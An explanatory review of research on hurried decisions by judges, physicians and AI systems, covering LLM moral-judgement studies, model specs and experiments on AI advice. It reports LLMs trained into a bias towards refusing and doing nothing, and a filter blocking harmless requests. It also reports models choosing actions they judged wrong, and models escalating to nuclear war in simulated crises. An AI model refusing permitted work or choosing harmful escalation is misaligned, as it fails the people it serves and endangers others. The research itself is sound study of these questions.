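The judges who beat the algorithm were no more experienced than the others and had similar political affiliations, but they were far less likely to have worked in law enforcement. Both groups overrode the algorithm about equally often and used the facts in its formula similarly. The better judges' advantage seems to come from how they used facts that the formula left out. In a survey, they said they gave more weight to a defendant's mental health, drug use and financial resources, while the others said they gave more weight to demographic factors such as race.

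The court records fit this explanation. The better judges more often made treatment or counselling a condition of release. The less successful judges gave too much weight to weak clues, such as an address in another state. They also became harsher after someone else who had been released was arrested for a serious violent crime, even though that arrest was almost irrelevant to the defendant in front of them. In Meehl's terms, the better judges could recognise a broken leg, while the others often saw one where there was none. These explanations are less certain than the main result because Angelova and colleagues did not randomly assign which judges received the extra information.

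A special concern about violent crime doesn't explain why most judges did worse. Angelova and colleagues found similar results when they analysed missed court dates, new arrests and violent offences separately, and when they weighted different kinds of misconduct by their cost to society. But some judges may have pursued aims that the law didn't allow. For example, a judge who wanted to spare parents from jail could appear unskilled even if she predicted the risk perfectly.

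A more cautious method produces a lower estimate. Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions* reports on a study by Ashesh Rambachan, who estimated that at least 20% of New York City judges made systematic mistakes in predicting risk. Rambachan allowed for a range of possible preferences and identified a mistake only when none of them could explain a judge's choices, so his figure is a minimum. It also measures something different from the 90%, because a judge can predict less accurately than an algorithm without making a mistake that this method can prove.

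Judges' own interests can affect their choices too. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that, just before a vote, judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow a recommendation to jail a high-risk defendant. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct by defendants hardly changed. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright) found that a recommendation to be lenient increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases. One possible reason is that judges who follow the algorithm expect less blame if the defendant commits a crime.

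### Two judges who agree about the risk

Comparing judges and algorithms at the same release rate shows which is better at choosing whom to release. It doesn't show how many people to release, which depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Suppose two judges agree that a defendant has a 30% chance of missing court. One thinks a missed court date is as bad as jailing someone who would have come back, so she jails people only when the risk is above 50%. The other thinks a missed date is four times as bad as jailing someone unnecessarily, so he jails them when it is above 20%. She would therefore release the defendant, and he would not.

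The designers of a bail algorithm have to choose such a limit, as the designers of Green and Mehr's tree did, and more accurate predictions would not show whether 20% or 50% was right. The problem is harder at sentencing because the law lets judges consider several aims at once. Angelova and colleagues note that this makes it hard to measure whether human discretion improves sentencing decisions.

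The Boston test compared how well the model and the physicians could name a patient's illness, but not how they would choose between that patient and another who needed the same bed. The triage studies come closer to measuring this trade-off because they count both missed emergencies and patients rated too urgent, but somebody still has to decide how many patients should wait longer so that the department misses one fewer emergency.

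## Does an AI system weigh considerations fairly when it answers quickly?

An LLM asked which of two patients should get a bed can answer in about a second. Its answer implies some judgement of how much each patient's claim matters, even if nobody gave it point values or a risk limit. Developers influence that judgement through training but can't inspect it directly, so researchers have to infer from the model's answers how much weight it gives each claim.

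### Four tests on one dilemma

Consider again the full intensive care unit and the young man with suspected meningitis. Suppose one current patient, a woman recovering from surgery, could probably manage on an ordinary ward. The physician asks an LLM, "Should I move her to make room for him?", and it immediately answers no. Researchers could test that answer in four ways:

1. Let the model reason before it answers the same question. If the answer changes, the quick one probably left something out, although longer reasoning can also go wrong.
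2. Turn the question round to "Should I keep her in the unit?" A model that answered no before should now answer yes.
3. Change a fact. If the nearest free bed is three hours away instead of ten minutes, the case for moving her is stronger, and the model should recommend it more often. If only the young man's nationality changes, the answer should stay the same.
4. Compare the answer with careful human judgement, for instance by using an expert rubric that gives marks for considering the danger of moving her.

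A badly unbalanced model can pass several of these tests, as three imaginary ones show:

| How the model decides | Same answer after reasoning | Consistent when the question is turned round | Responds to the distance | Considers what experts consider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "no" | Yes | No | No | No |
| Always keeps the current patient | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Looks only at the distance to the next bed | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

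All three ignore the woman's condition, but only the comparison with experts catches the last one.

### Biases towards "no" and towards doing nothing

Reversing the question exposed a large bias in the LLMs of 2024. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) first gave 22 dilemmas to several LLMs and to 285 people from a representative American sample. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) lists the models as GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1. In the 13 moral dilemmas, such as whether to report wrongdoing at work, the models favoured doing nothing more strongly than people did, whether or not acting meant breaking a moral rule.

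The other nine problems set self-interest against the common good, and the models seemed more altruistic than people. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives the example of somebody who hates a job that helps many people. People chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required them to act. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it required none. Much of their apparent altruism was therefore a preference for leaving things as they were.

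Cheung and colleagues then ran two more experiments, with 474 and 491 people, and found that most of the models were also biased towards the word "no". Suppose a model answers yes to "Should I move her?" 30% of the time and yes to "Should I keep her?" 40% of the time. Because answering no to the second question means recommending the move, the model recommends moving her 30% of the time with the first wording and 60% with the second, a difference of 30 percentage points. 404 Media reports that, in everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit, this difference averaged 4.6 points for people and between 9.8 and 33.7 points for the four models. A physician with ten minutes might ask the question both ways and notice the contradiction, but a physician with ten seconds would only have time to ask once.

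Training for use as a chatbot seems to have caused both biases, at least in Llama 3.1. The chatbot version showed them, but the version that had only learned to predict text did not, and neither did a version trained further on data from psychology experiments. Maximilian Maier, one of the researchers, told Dolan that the biases came from training the model towards what the company and its users considered good behaviour.

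The people in these experiments weren't experts, so a difference between them and a model doesn't show which is right. But the bias towards "no" is a fault by any standard, because the model contradicts itself. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that LLMs' answers were highly sensitive to changes as small as replacing "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)". They conclude that earlier claims about the moral judgements of LLMs cannot be upheld. Xu, Zhu and Yan varied protected attributes of the people in four dilemmas. Across 50,400 trials, all nine LLMs showed significant bias, though its direction depended on the model and the dilemma.

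### Does reasoning change the verdict?

Little research from 2026 varies how long a current model reasons about a conflict of values. The most direct comparison is *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026), which gave 100 scenarios to five models. Each model answered every scenario three times with its reasoning mode off, or at its lowest setting, and three times with it on. Madur compared the majority verdicts under the two conditions.

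| Model | Average reasoning (tokens) | Scenarios in which the verdict changed | Scenarios in which the stated ethical theory changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33 | 1% | 9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84 | 6% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 532 | 1% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 912 | 8% | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 2,639 | 9% | 15% |

Reasoning seldom changed the verdict, and these small figures may overstate its effect. When Madur repeated a question in the same mode, models gave inconsistent verdicts on up to 7 of the 100 scenarios, so some of the changes are probably chance. However, Claude wrote only 33 tokens on average, about two sentences, so its result is weak evidence of what long reasoning would do.

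The scenarios also included many famous ones, such as the runaway trolley that will kill five people unless somebody diverts it towards one. All five models approve of diverting it, but all have almost certainly met the case in training, so they may be repeating a familiar answer whether or not they reason first. The 21 scenarios on which the models disagreed when they answered immediately are more informative. On average, 5.4 of the 10 possible pairs of models agreed on these scenarios without reasoning, and 6.7 agreed after reasoning. Madur treats this as a hint, because the result would not be statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons in the study. Agreement between models is also weak evidence of fairness, since they could all make the same mistake.

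Reasoning may have made some models less sensitive to who was involved. The models were tested on ten sets of scenarios, and within each set the scenarios differed only in details such as a person's race, religion or age. DeepSeek gave inconsistent verdicts on three sets without reasoning and one with it. GPT-5.5 and Qwen each went from two sets to one, and the other two models stayed at one. Madur recommends reasoning for decisions where fairness matters, but the improvement was only four sets across three models.

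All five models gave the same verdict on at least nine of ten pairs of reworded scenarios, which is more consistent than the findings on older models would suggest. But Madur reworded the scenario without systematically reversing the question, so newer models could still lean towards "no".

*Principled Under Pressure* (2026) measures whether reasoning helps models act on their own moral judgement in scenarios that pressure them to break a norm. Two of the models tended to choose actions they judged wrong. Both did so less often when they thought about what was at stake before acting. This helped more than an unrelated task of the same length, so the benefit didn't come only from writing more text. For OLMo-3, one of the two models, the extra reduction was about 8 percentage points.

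It is less clear how much reasoning is needed. Even 64 tokens of reasoning reduced one model's wrong choices by about 20 points. OLMo-3 usually reached the 512-token limit before it finished reasoning. When allowed to continue to 2,048 tokens on 16 scenarios, it kept the same decision in 12, and the four changes went in both directions. Briefly considering the stakes may therefore bring much of the benefit of longer reasoning, but 16 scenarios are too few to establish that.

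Reasoning brings larger gains in problems with an answer that researchers can calculate. *Late but Valuable* (2026) tested decisions about whether to accept, reject or continue. The final action was the best one in 668 of 1,200 cases with reasoning and in 74 without it. The share of answers arriving within 10 seconds fell from 99.8% at low effort to 91.1% at high effort. These problems involve no conflict of values, so the results show that a quick answer can be poorly calculated, not that it neglects anyone's interests.

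### Marking the reasons as well as the verdict

*MoReBench* (2025) scores the reasoning of LLMs on 1,000 moral scenarios, using 23,018 criteria written by 53 experts, mostly in moral philosophy. The experts weighted each criterion from +3 (critically important) to −3 (critically harmful). In the intensive care case, noticing the danger to the woman might earn 3 points, asking how far away the next bed is might earn 2, and suggesting that the young man go without treatment might lose 3.

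The reasoning of 14 models did better at avoiding harmful or illegal advice than at explaining how the considerations bear on one another. On average, it satisfied 81.1% of the criteria for the first and 47.9% of the criteria for the second, which come closest to measuring balance. (The paper's text gives lower averages, 77.5% and 41.5%, but these don't match its own figures for each model.) On the second group of criteria, Qwen3-235B scored highest at 65.1%, while GPT-5 scored 51.5% and Gemini-2.5-Pro scored 26.9%.

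Some of these differences may reflect what the researchers could see. For models from companies such as OpenAI, they usually had only a summary of the reasoning, which may have left out considerations that were in the original. An LLM also did the marking, and it agreed with human experts well but not perfectly. The criteria seem reasonably neutral, because when experts wrote good arguments for opposite conclusions in the same 30 cases, the two sets earned almost the same average score, 0.53 and 0.55.

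Longer answers can score higher here too, so *MoReBench* also reports a score adjusted for length. It multiplies the average score by 1,000 and divides by the average number of characters. A model that scores 60 with 3,000 characters of reasoning would drop to 20, while one that scores 40 with 1,000 characters would stay at 40. In four of the five model families with several sizes, a smaller model had the best score before the adjustment and the largest had the best score after it.

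The researchers justify this adjustment partly by the limited time people have for real dilemmas, but character count is only a rough measure of time. A large model may take longer to write 1,000 characters than a small one takes to write 3,000. The adjusted score also compares different models at the lengths they produced, so it doesn't show which considerations a single model would leave out if it had to stop early, as people do when hurried.

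### What a deadline did in simulated nuclear crises

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. In 21 games, each side chose its action each turn without seeing the other's. The options ranged from surrender, through diplomacy and conventional fighting, to full nuclear war. Payne scored each option on a scale the models couldn't see, where 125 is nuclear signalling, 450 is the use of tactical nuclear weapons, 850 is a threat of strategic nuclear attack and 1,000 is full nuclear war.

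Nine games had no stated deadline, and the scenario set one in the other twelve. Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games against the other models, and the median of its most extreme action in each game was 175. With a deadline, it won six of eight, and the median rose to 900. Claude won all six of its games without a deadline and two of six with one, while its median stayed at about 850.

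In one game with a deadline, GPT-5.2 was mostly restrained for 18 turns. On turn 19, just before the end, it chose a large nuclear campaign, which scores 725. The simulation sometimes replaces an action with a more extreme one to represent an accident, and it replaced this campaign with full nuclear war. GPT-5.2's only other full nuclear war also came from such an accident, after it had chosen a final nuclear warning, which scores 950. Gemini was the only model that deliberately chose full nuclear war.

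These results don't show that GPT-5.2 escalated because it had less time to think. The deadline in Payne's study limited the number of turns, and on every turn the models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's action and then chose their own. They could therefore reason as fully on the last turn as on the first.

A stated deadline is a fact about the situation, and it can change what a careful player should do. If a country is losing and the game ends next turn, waiting guarantees defeat and the opponent has little chance to retaliate. A player who cared only about winning might escalate after hours of thought. Less computation leaves the facts as they are but gives the model fewer steps in which to consider them. The two can occur separately or together:

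| | Model can reason fully | Model must answer at once |
|---|---|---|
| No deadline in the prompt | Madur's reasoning mode | Madur's quick mode |
| Deadline in the prompt | Payne's games with a time limit | Neither study |

An emergency would usually involve both a stated deadline and limited computation, a combination these studies did not test. Stating a deadline might also reduce computation, since *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* found that most models wrote less when a prompt sounded urgent. To separate the effects, a researcher would have to state the deadline in only some trials and keep the amount of reasoning the same in all of them.

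Even the effect of the stated deadline is uncertain. Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so the games with a time limit also had different stories and stakes, and GPT-5.2 played only four games without a deadline. The shift is still a good reason to test a model with and without deadlines, because the restraint GPT-5.2 showed in one set of scenarios did not carry over to the other. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, with or without a time limit.

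### Fixed rules or trained judgement

Developers can try to make quick answers dependable by giving a model fixed rules or by training its judgement. A rule such as "never move a current patient for a newcomer" takes almost no time to apply, and a hospital can predict the model's answer. But the rule gives the wrong answer if the current patient was about to leave intensive care anyway and the newcomer will die without a bed. A model with good judgement could identify the exception, but the hospital would need to test it on many cases to find out whether its judgement is good.

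In its 2026 constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic generally prefers good judgement to strict rules, but lists a few things the models must never do. OpenAI's Model Spec combines broad principles, such as assuming that users have good intentions, with more specific rules. Both documents describe how the companies want their models to behave, which may differ from how they actually behave.

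To study this question, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues generated more than 300,000 requests that set one value against another (*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, 2025). In one, a user with a board meeting in 30 minutes asks for a paragraph promising, without caveats, that moving to cloud computing will definitely halve costs. The model has to choose between following the instruction and being accurate.

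One study had an LLM score answers from 12 models on how strongly each answer favoured or opposed each value, from 0 to 6. Disagreement counted as high when the standard deviation of the scores was at least 1.5, as when half the models' answers scored 6 and half scored 3. In more than 70,000 scenarios, most of the models diverged widely. Claude models tended to put ethical responsibility first, Gemini emphasised emotional depth, and OpenAI's models and Grok favoured efficiency. A hurried user who consults only one model may therefore get its developer's priorities without realising that another model would have given different advice.

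Disagreement among the models can reveal gaps in their rules, though it doesn't by itself show that any of them weighs values unfairly. Zhang and colleagues asked three LLMs to judge whether five OpenAI models had followed the Model Spec. The judges found that all five answers violated it in 1.1% of a random sample of scenarios and in 5.1% of scenarios where the five models disagreed strongly. If the rules were clear and consistent, a wider range of answers should make it more likely that at least one complied. In some cases where all five failed, the researchers found that the principles contradicted each other. For example, refusing a request that might serve legitimate research violated the principle of assuming good intentions, while fulfilling it violated a safety principle.

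The judges often read the same rules differently, and any two agreed on only 68% to 77% of answers. For example, one user asked how banks assess loans and received a simplified example. One judge approved the answer because it was clearly educational, but another objected that it lacked a disclaimer about financial advice. Written rules are less predictable than they look because someone still has to decide when they apply.

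More rigid safeguards avoid some of this uncertainty but cause other errors. Claude 4 Opus had a separate filter to block dangerous biology questions, and Zhang and colleagues found that it also blocked a harmless request for a plan to study synthetic biology. A company might accept such errors to prevent a catastrophe, but a hospital could not accept a similar filter that blocked urgent questions about drug doses.

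### Prepared judgement or a fluent default

A quick answer may be good because it draws on earlier learning. The fire commanders Klein interviewed used years of experience to recognise situations in seconds, and an LLM might similarly apply in one step what it learned from many cases in training. If so, further reasoning would seldom change its verdict, and Madur found that it seldom did.

The same finding would appear if the model had a default answer and used the extra time to justify it. Madur's models changed the ethical theory they cited more often than they changed the verdict, which fits this explanation. Their brief explanations in quick mode can't show whether it is correct, because the prompt asked for the verdict first, and reasons written afterwards can't have influenced it. Cheung and colleagues' comparison of the Llama versions shows that training can produce a habit, such as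 answering "no", instead of sound judgement.

The best way to tell the two explanations apart is to change relevant facts in a case the model is unlikely to have seen before. Suppose that when the model reasons first, it recommends moving the woman 20% of the time if the next free bed is ten minutes away and 70% of the time if it is three hours away. If the rate in its quick answers rises from 20% to 65%, the distance affects those answers almost as much as the reasoned ones. If the rate rises only from 20% to 22%, the distance hardly affects them. The researchers would then repeat the comparison for the danger of moving her and the young man's chance of survival, because the quick answers might depend on one consideration and not the others.

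## Does AI advice help a person who is short of time?

Researchers use two standards to judge whether an AI system's advice helps a person. The easier one to meet is that the person decides better with the advice than without it. The stricter one, *complementarity*, is that the person and the AI system together decide better than either would alone.

### Better than the person, worse than the better of the two

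*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each measured how well people did alone, an AI system did alone, and the two did together. Many had several versions, which gave 370 comparisons in all.

The experiments used different scales, so Vaccaro and colleagues converted every result to *Hedges' g*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores. If the typical spread of physicians' test scores is 10 points, a g of −0.23 means an average loss of 2.3 points.

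| Comparison | Average g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| People with AI against people alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| People with AI against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, in tasks with a fixed set of options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The same, in tasks such as writing or drawing | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The same, where people alone beat the AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
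| The same, where the AI alone beat people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

People usually did better with AI advice than without it, but on average they did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. This second comparison is slightly too strict when the person and the AI have similar scores, because the higher score may be partly luck. A hospital that must by law leave the decision to a physician should care more about whether advice helps the physician than about whether the advised physician beats the better of the two alone.

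The last two rows suggest that people benefit most from advice on tasks they are already good at. Vaccaro and colleagues describe one team that used the same set-up for several tasks. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and people with the AI 69%. For identifying birds, the figures were 81%, 73% and 90%. In over 95% of the systems in the analysis, the person made the final decision, so the result depended on whether they could tell good advice from bad. Someone who knows birds can probably do that, but someone who is almost guessing about hotel reviews can't.

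Researchers have often tried to help by showing how confident the AI is or why it gave its answer, but neither made a significant difference on average. Results varied widely between experiments, so the averages are a poor guide to any particular task. The experiments also used AI systems older than today's. If newer systems beat people at more tasks, more decisions will fall into the group where people and AI together did worst, unless people also get better at using advice.

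### Advice before or after a first answer

The meta-analysis did not separate hurried people from unhurried ones. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2024) did, using a game in which people prescribed medicines to sick aliens. Each puzzle listed an alien's symptoms and rules linking symptoms to medicines. The best medicine earned 1 point, a medicine that worked but treated fewer symptoms earned half a point, and a wrong one earned nothing. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a half-point one 20% and a wrong one 20%, so by itself it would have averaged 0.70 points per puzzle.

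Some participants saw the AI's recommendation, with a short explanation, together with the puzzle. Others gave their own answer first, then saw the recommendation and could change their answer. A third group got a random mixture of these two arrangements and puzzles without advice, and a fourth never got advice. To create time pressure, the researchers showed one clock for the whole session and another that counted down from 60 seconds for each alien. If the second clock ran out, its digits turned red and went below zero, but nothing else happened.

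In the first experiment, 159 people alternated between five-minute blocks with and without the clocks. People who had worked with the clocks stayed fast in later blocks without them, which made the two conditions harder to compare. So in the second experiment, each of 316 people spent 20 minutes either with the clocks or without them.

| Arrangement | Score without and with clocks | Seconds per puzzle without and with clocks | Overreliance without and with clocks |
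|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 0.66 and 0.51 | 86 and 44 | – |
| Advice first | 0.77 and 0.74 | 76 and 41 | 41% and 59% |
| Own answer first | 0.79 and 0.76 | 79 and 55 | 36% and 44% |
| Random mixture | 0.73 and 0.73 | 76 and 54 | 50% and 44% |

Overreliance here is the share of the AI's second-best and wrong recommendations that people adopted.

Advice helped hurried people more than unhurried ones. Seeing advice first raised the score by 0.11 points per puzzle without time pressure and by 0.23 points with it. Time pressure lowered the score by 0.15 points for people without advice, but by only 0.03 points for people who saw advice first.

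But hurried people were also less critical of the advice. In the second experiment, when the advice came first, overreliance rose from 41% to 59% under time pressure. The rise in the first experiment, from 51% to 56%, could be chance. The larger increase did little damage to the average score because most of the AI's recommendations were good. If a hospital's AI were wrong more often, or wrong about the most dangerous cases, the same overreliance could do much more harm.

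Under time pressure, people who saw the AI's advice before answering took 14 seconds less per alien than people who answered first, and their scores were not significantly lower. At these averages, a person could treat about 29 aliens in 20 minutes and earn about 22 points by seeing the advice first, or treat 22 aliens and earn about 17 points by answering first. Seeing the advice first is therefore better if many patients are waiting and a poor prescription merely fails to help. Answering first would be better if each point missed did more than about twice as much harm as each point earned did good.

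Some people did achieve complementarity. Swaroop and colleagues split the participants who got advice in half by how often they overrelied on it. Only the half that overrelied less scored higher than both the AI alone and the people without advice, whether or not they were hurried. This difference follows partly from the definition of overreliance, because adopting poor recommendations lowers the score. The researchers therefore also sorted people by their overreliance in the first ten minutes and compared their scores in the last ten, and found much the same difference.

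People who overrelied more on the AI may do better if they answer before seeing its advice. On hard puzzles under time pressure, those in the mixture group scored 55% when advice came first and 70% when they had to answer first. People who overrelied less scored about the same either way, so making them answer first would only slow them down. The researchers looked for these patterns after seeing the main results, and the participants were members of the public who had every relevant fact on the screen. An emergency physician has knowledge that isn't on the screen, which might help her notice bad advice more quickly.

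### When it makes sense to follow weaker advice

Following advice from a system that is less accurate than you are can be sensible if working out your own answer takes too much time. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, derive a rule for this. A person who wants the best expected result should accept the AI's answer when

P(AI) ≥ P(person) − effort / (reward + penalty)

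Here P is the chance of being right, effort is the work needed to reach the answer, reward is what a right answer earns and penalty is what a wrong one loses.

Suppose a right answer earns 10 points, a wrong one loses 10, and working out the answer takes time worth 2 points. Being right instead of wrong makes a difference of 20 points, so the time saved by following an AI makes up for a loss of 2/20, or 10 percentage points, in accuracy. A person who would be right 80% of the time should therefore follow any AI that is right at least 70% of the time. If a queue of patients doubles the value of that time to 4 points, the threshold falls to 60%. If the reward and the penalty then rise to 50 points each, the threshold rises to 76%.

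Under the rule, accepting weaker advice is more reasonable when time is short and less reasonable when the stakes are high. Some of the overreliance in the alien game may therefore have been worthwhile, since occasionally following poor advice left time for more patients. But the person who saves effort may not be the one harmed by a mistake, as when a tired physician accepts doubtful advice to spare herself work and puts her patient at risk.

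Holstein and colleagues tested whether money could correct this. They gave 180 people five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted images with an AI's help. One group earned a fixed amount for every right answer. Another earned less for each right answer but got a bonus for working out the answer themselves when the AI was unsure. On images that people usually judge better than the AI, the first group was right 49.9% of the time and the second 57.3%.

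That gain is less certain than Holstein and colleagues report. They describe it as highly significant, but a difference of a quarter of a standard deviation between groups of 60 could ordinarily be due to chance, so the result may depend on how they weighted the data. The bonus also slowed people down. The second group completed 23.6 images on average and the first 25.4. Multiplying by their overall accuracy gives roughly 15.4 and 16.3 right answers, so the more accurate group probably got fewer images right in the five minutes available. A third group received a bonus for any answer they worked out themselves, but some collected it by choosing to solve the image and then entering the AI's suggestion.

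### Stakes and hurry in the same experiment

Haduong and Smith (2024), in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, tested the same 302 people under high stakes and under time pressure. Participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, saw the AI's advice, then answered again. They normally earned 50 cents for a right answer. In the high-stakes version, they also lost 80 cents for a wrong one. In the hurried version, they earned the 50 cents only if they answered within 30 seconds. The researchers chose the reviews so that the advice was right exactly half the time.

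The threat of losing money made people spend 40% longer on their first answer, which fits the rule above, but their accuracy hardly changed. The threat improved their use of advice only when the AI explained its advice by highlighting words in the review. They then accepted correct advice more often than people who saw the same highlighting with no money at risk. When the AI gave a written explanation instead, the threat made their use of advice worse. Thinking longer may have helped little because people are nearly guessing at this task, with an accuracy of about 55% without help.

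Time limits had a clearer effect, slightly lowering accuracy and generally making people use advice less well. One participant said, "I ended up relying on the AI's decision and just went with it."

Hurried people who saw explanations seem to have become worse at telling good advice from bad. Haduong and Smith measured how often people accepted correct advice after giving a wrong first answer, and how often they kept a right answer when the advice was wrong. This group did worse on both measures. Following the AI more could explain the second result but not the first, because it would have led them to accept correct advice more often.

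Most people who reviewed under a time limit probably didn't need to hurry so much. They had 30 seconds per review, about as long as people took without a limit, but used only 20. Similarly, people in the alien game who saw advice first took 41 seconds when the suggested time was 60. In both experiments, people gave up time they could have spent checking the advice, which is the mistake of lowering the threshold further than the deadline requires.

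### Pathologists with ten seconds

Experts might handle advice better than the public. For *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts, most with over 15 years' experience, to estimate what percentage of the cells in each of 20 images were tumour cells. They did this first alone, then two weeks later with an AI's estimate on the screen. Each time, they had a ten-second countdown for half of the images.

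| | Average error without a countdown (percentage points) | Average error with a countdown (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 13.6 | 15.3 |
| With AI | 11.7 | 12.2 |

Hurried experts with the AI's help were on average more accurate than unhurried experts working alone. Some of that improvement could come from seeing the images a second time, although the two-week gap should have limited this.

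The experts also relied on the AI more when they were hurried. Rosbach and colleagues measured how far each expert's estimate moved from the first one towards the AI's. An expert who went from 30% to 40% after seeing the AI's estimate of 50% had moved halfway, which scores 0.5. The average score rose from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it. More experienced people relied on the AI less.

The measure counts any change as reliance, even one the AI didn't cause. An expert who ignored the AI's 50% but happened to answer 35% the second time would score 0.25. If the countdown made people's estimates more erratic, their scores would rise even if the AI had no more influence. But in a separate statistical model, the AI's estimate had more weight in the experts' answers under time pressure, 0.48 against 0.41 without it. Relying more on the AI would be reasonable, since the experts' own estimates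 were less accurate when they had to hurry.

The AI made the experts' estimates more accurate on average, but there was no sign that it improved a decision that depends on them. Some genetic tests need a sample in which at least 25% of the cells are tumour cells, so it matters whether an estimate falls below that threshold. The experts moved an estimate across the threshold to agree with the AI 67 times. This corrected a mistake in 29 cases and replaced a right answer with a wrong one in 38, a difference small enough to be chance.

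Wrong changes were equally common with and without the countdown, at 19 out of 280 estimates (about 7%) in each condition. But those made under the countdown were further from the truth, off by an average of 28 percentage points, compared with 19 without it. An earlier report on the same experiment, *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024), adds that in these cases the hurried experts had moved further towards the AI's wrong estimate. Both differences are uncertain because there were only 19 cases in each group.

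### Why hurry sometimes makes people ignore advice

Other experiments have found that people follow advice less when time is short. Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023), in *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, had people give a first answer, see the AI's suggestion and then make a final decision. According to Swaroop and colleagues, people usually followed the AI less when they had less time for the final decision, but cutting the time before the first answer had no consistent effect.

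One explanation for both this result and the alien game's is that people often start from the first answer they have and adjust it as they think, and hurry cuts the adjustment short. A hurried person therefore stays close to whichever answer came first, the AI's or their own. Those who answer before seeing the AI's advice may ignore it even when it is good, because they have no time to consider it. But this explanation is incomplete, because hurried people in the alien game also overrelied on the AI slightly more when they had answered first.

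A luggage-screening study by Rieger and Manzey shows how hard these results are to summarise. Participants had either 9 or 4.5 seconds to inspect an X-ray image. Rosbach and colleagues cite the study as evidence that people rely less on automation when time is short. Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*, cite it for the many wrong recommendations that people accepted. Both could be true, because people can follow advice less often overall and still accept too many wrong recommendations.

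### What two extra minutes buy

Advice takes time to request and read. Two randomised trials by Goh and colleagues suggest that the benefit of using GPT-4, an LLM that OpenAI released in 2023, may depend on the kind of decision. In the first, *Large language model influence on diagnostic reasoning* (2024), 50 physicians diagnosed written cases. Those who could use GPT-4 did not do significantly better than those who couldn't, although GPT-4 alone scored higher than the physicians. In the meta-analysis, too, people lost much of the benefit of an AI that was better than they were.

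The second trial, *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, tested decisions about what to do next, which are closer to balanced decisions. For example, a patient may have a lump in the lung that is probably cancer. An immediate biopsy may be best if the patient is unlikely to come back, a scan if they don't want an invasive procedure, and repeated images if they don't have long to live. Ninety-two physicians worked through up to five written cases in an hour, and graders scored their answers against a rubric written by experts.

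Physicians with GPT-4 scored 43.0 out of 100 and those without it scored 35.7, a gain of 6.5 points after adjusting for differences between physicians and cases. GPT-4 alone scored 43.7, so there was no sign that physicians with GPT-4 did better than the model alone, though the model's score was too imprecise to rule this out. Physicians with GPT-4 also spent more time on each case, about 13 minutes instead of 11 and a half. The adjusted difference was 119 seconds (confidence interval 17 to 221).

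A gain of 6.5 points in 119 seconds is about 3.3 points a minute. Under the first section's rule for when to stop thinking, consulting GPT-4 in this way is worthwhile only if each minute of delay loses less than 3.3 points on the same scale. Two minutes hardly matter when a physician is planning a biopsy for next week. They probably matter little for the young man with suspected meningitis if he is already receiving treatment while he waits for a bed. For a patient who has stopped breathing, the delay could lose far more than a better plan would gain.

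An emergency physician may not have two extra minutes, and the trial can't show whether a ten-second glance at the advice would bring the same benefit. Quicker use of the advice might still help, because each extra minute on a case was associated with only 0.6 more points, and physicians with GPT-4 still led by 5.4 points after the researchers adjusted for time. The benefit therefore seems to have come mostly from what GPT-4 wrote rather than from the extra time. But the physicians chose how long to spend, so this adjustment is weaker evidence than the trial's main result.

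The size of the gain is also uncertain because the rubric gave points for good suggestions but didn't deduct any for bad ones. Physicians with GPT-4 wrote longer answers, and adjusting for length reduced their lead to 3.7 points. In a separate check, graders rated the likelihood of harm as medium or high in 12.7% of answers written with GPT-4 and 14.3% of those written without it, so there was no clear sign that physicians with GPT-4 gave more dangerous answers.

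### Advice when the considerations conflict

Salatino and colleagues combined AI advice, time pressure and a conflict of values in one experiment. They asked 36 cadets and officers at the Royal Military Academy in Brussels to play drone operators who had to decide whether to attack a group of enemies. The right choice was clear in some scenarios, but in the difficult ones an attack could harm civilians or infrastructure, while holding back could put allied troops at risk. Participants had either 15 or 4 seconds to decide, with or without a recommendation from an AI.

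Salatino and colleagues expected hurried participants to rely more on the AI, but they report no effect of either time pressure or advice on how often people attacked. Participants attacked in 96% of the scenarios where an attack was clearly justified, 2% of those where it clearly wasn't, and 60% of the difficult ones.

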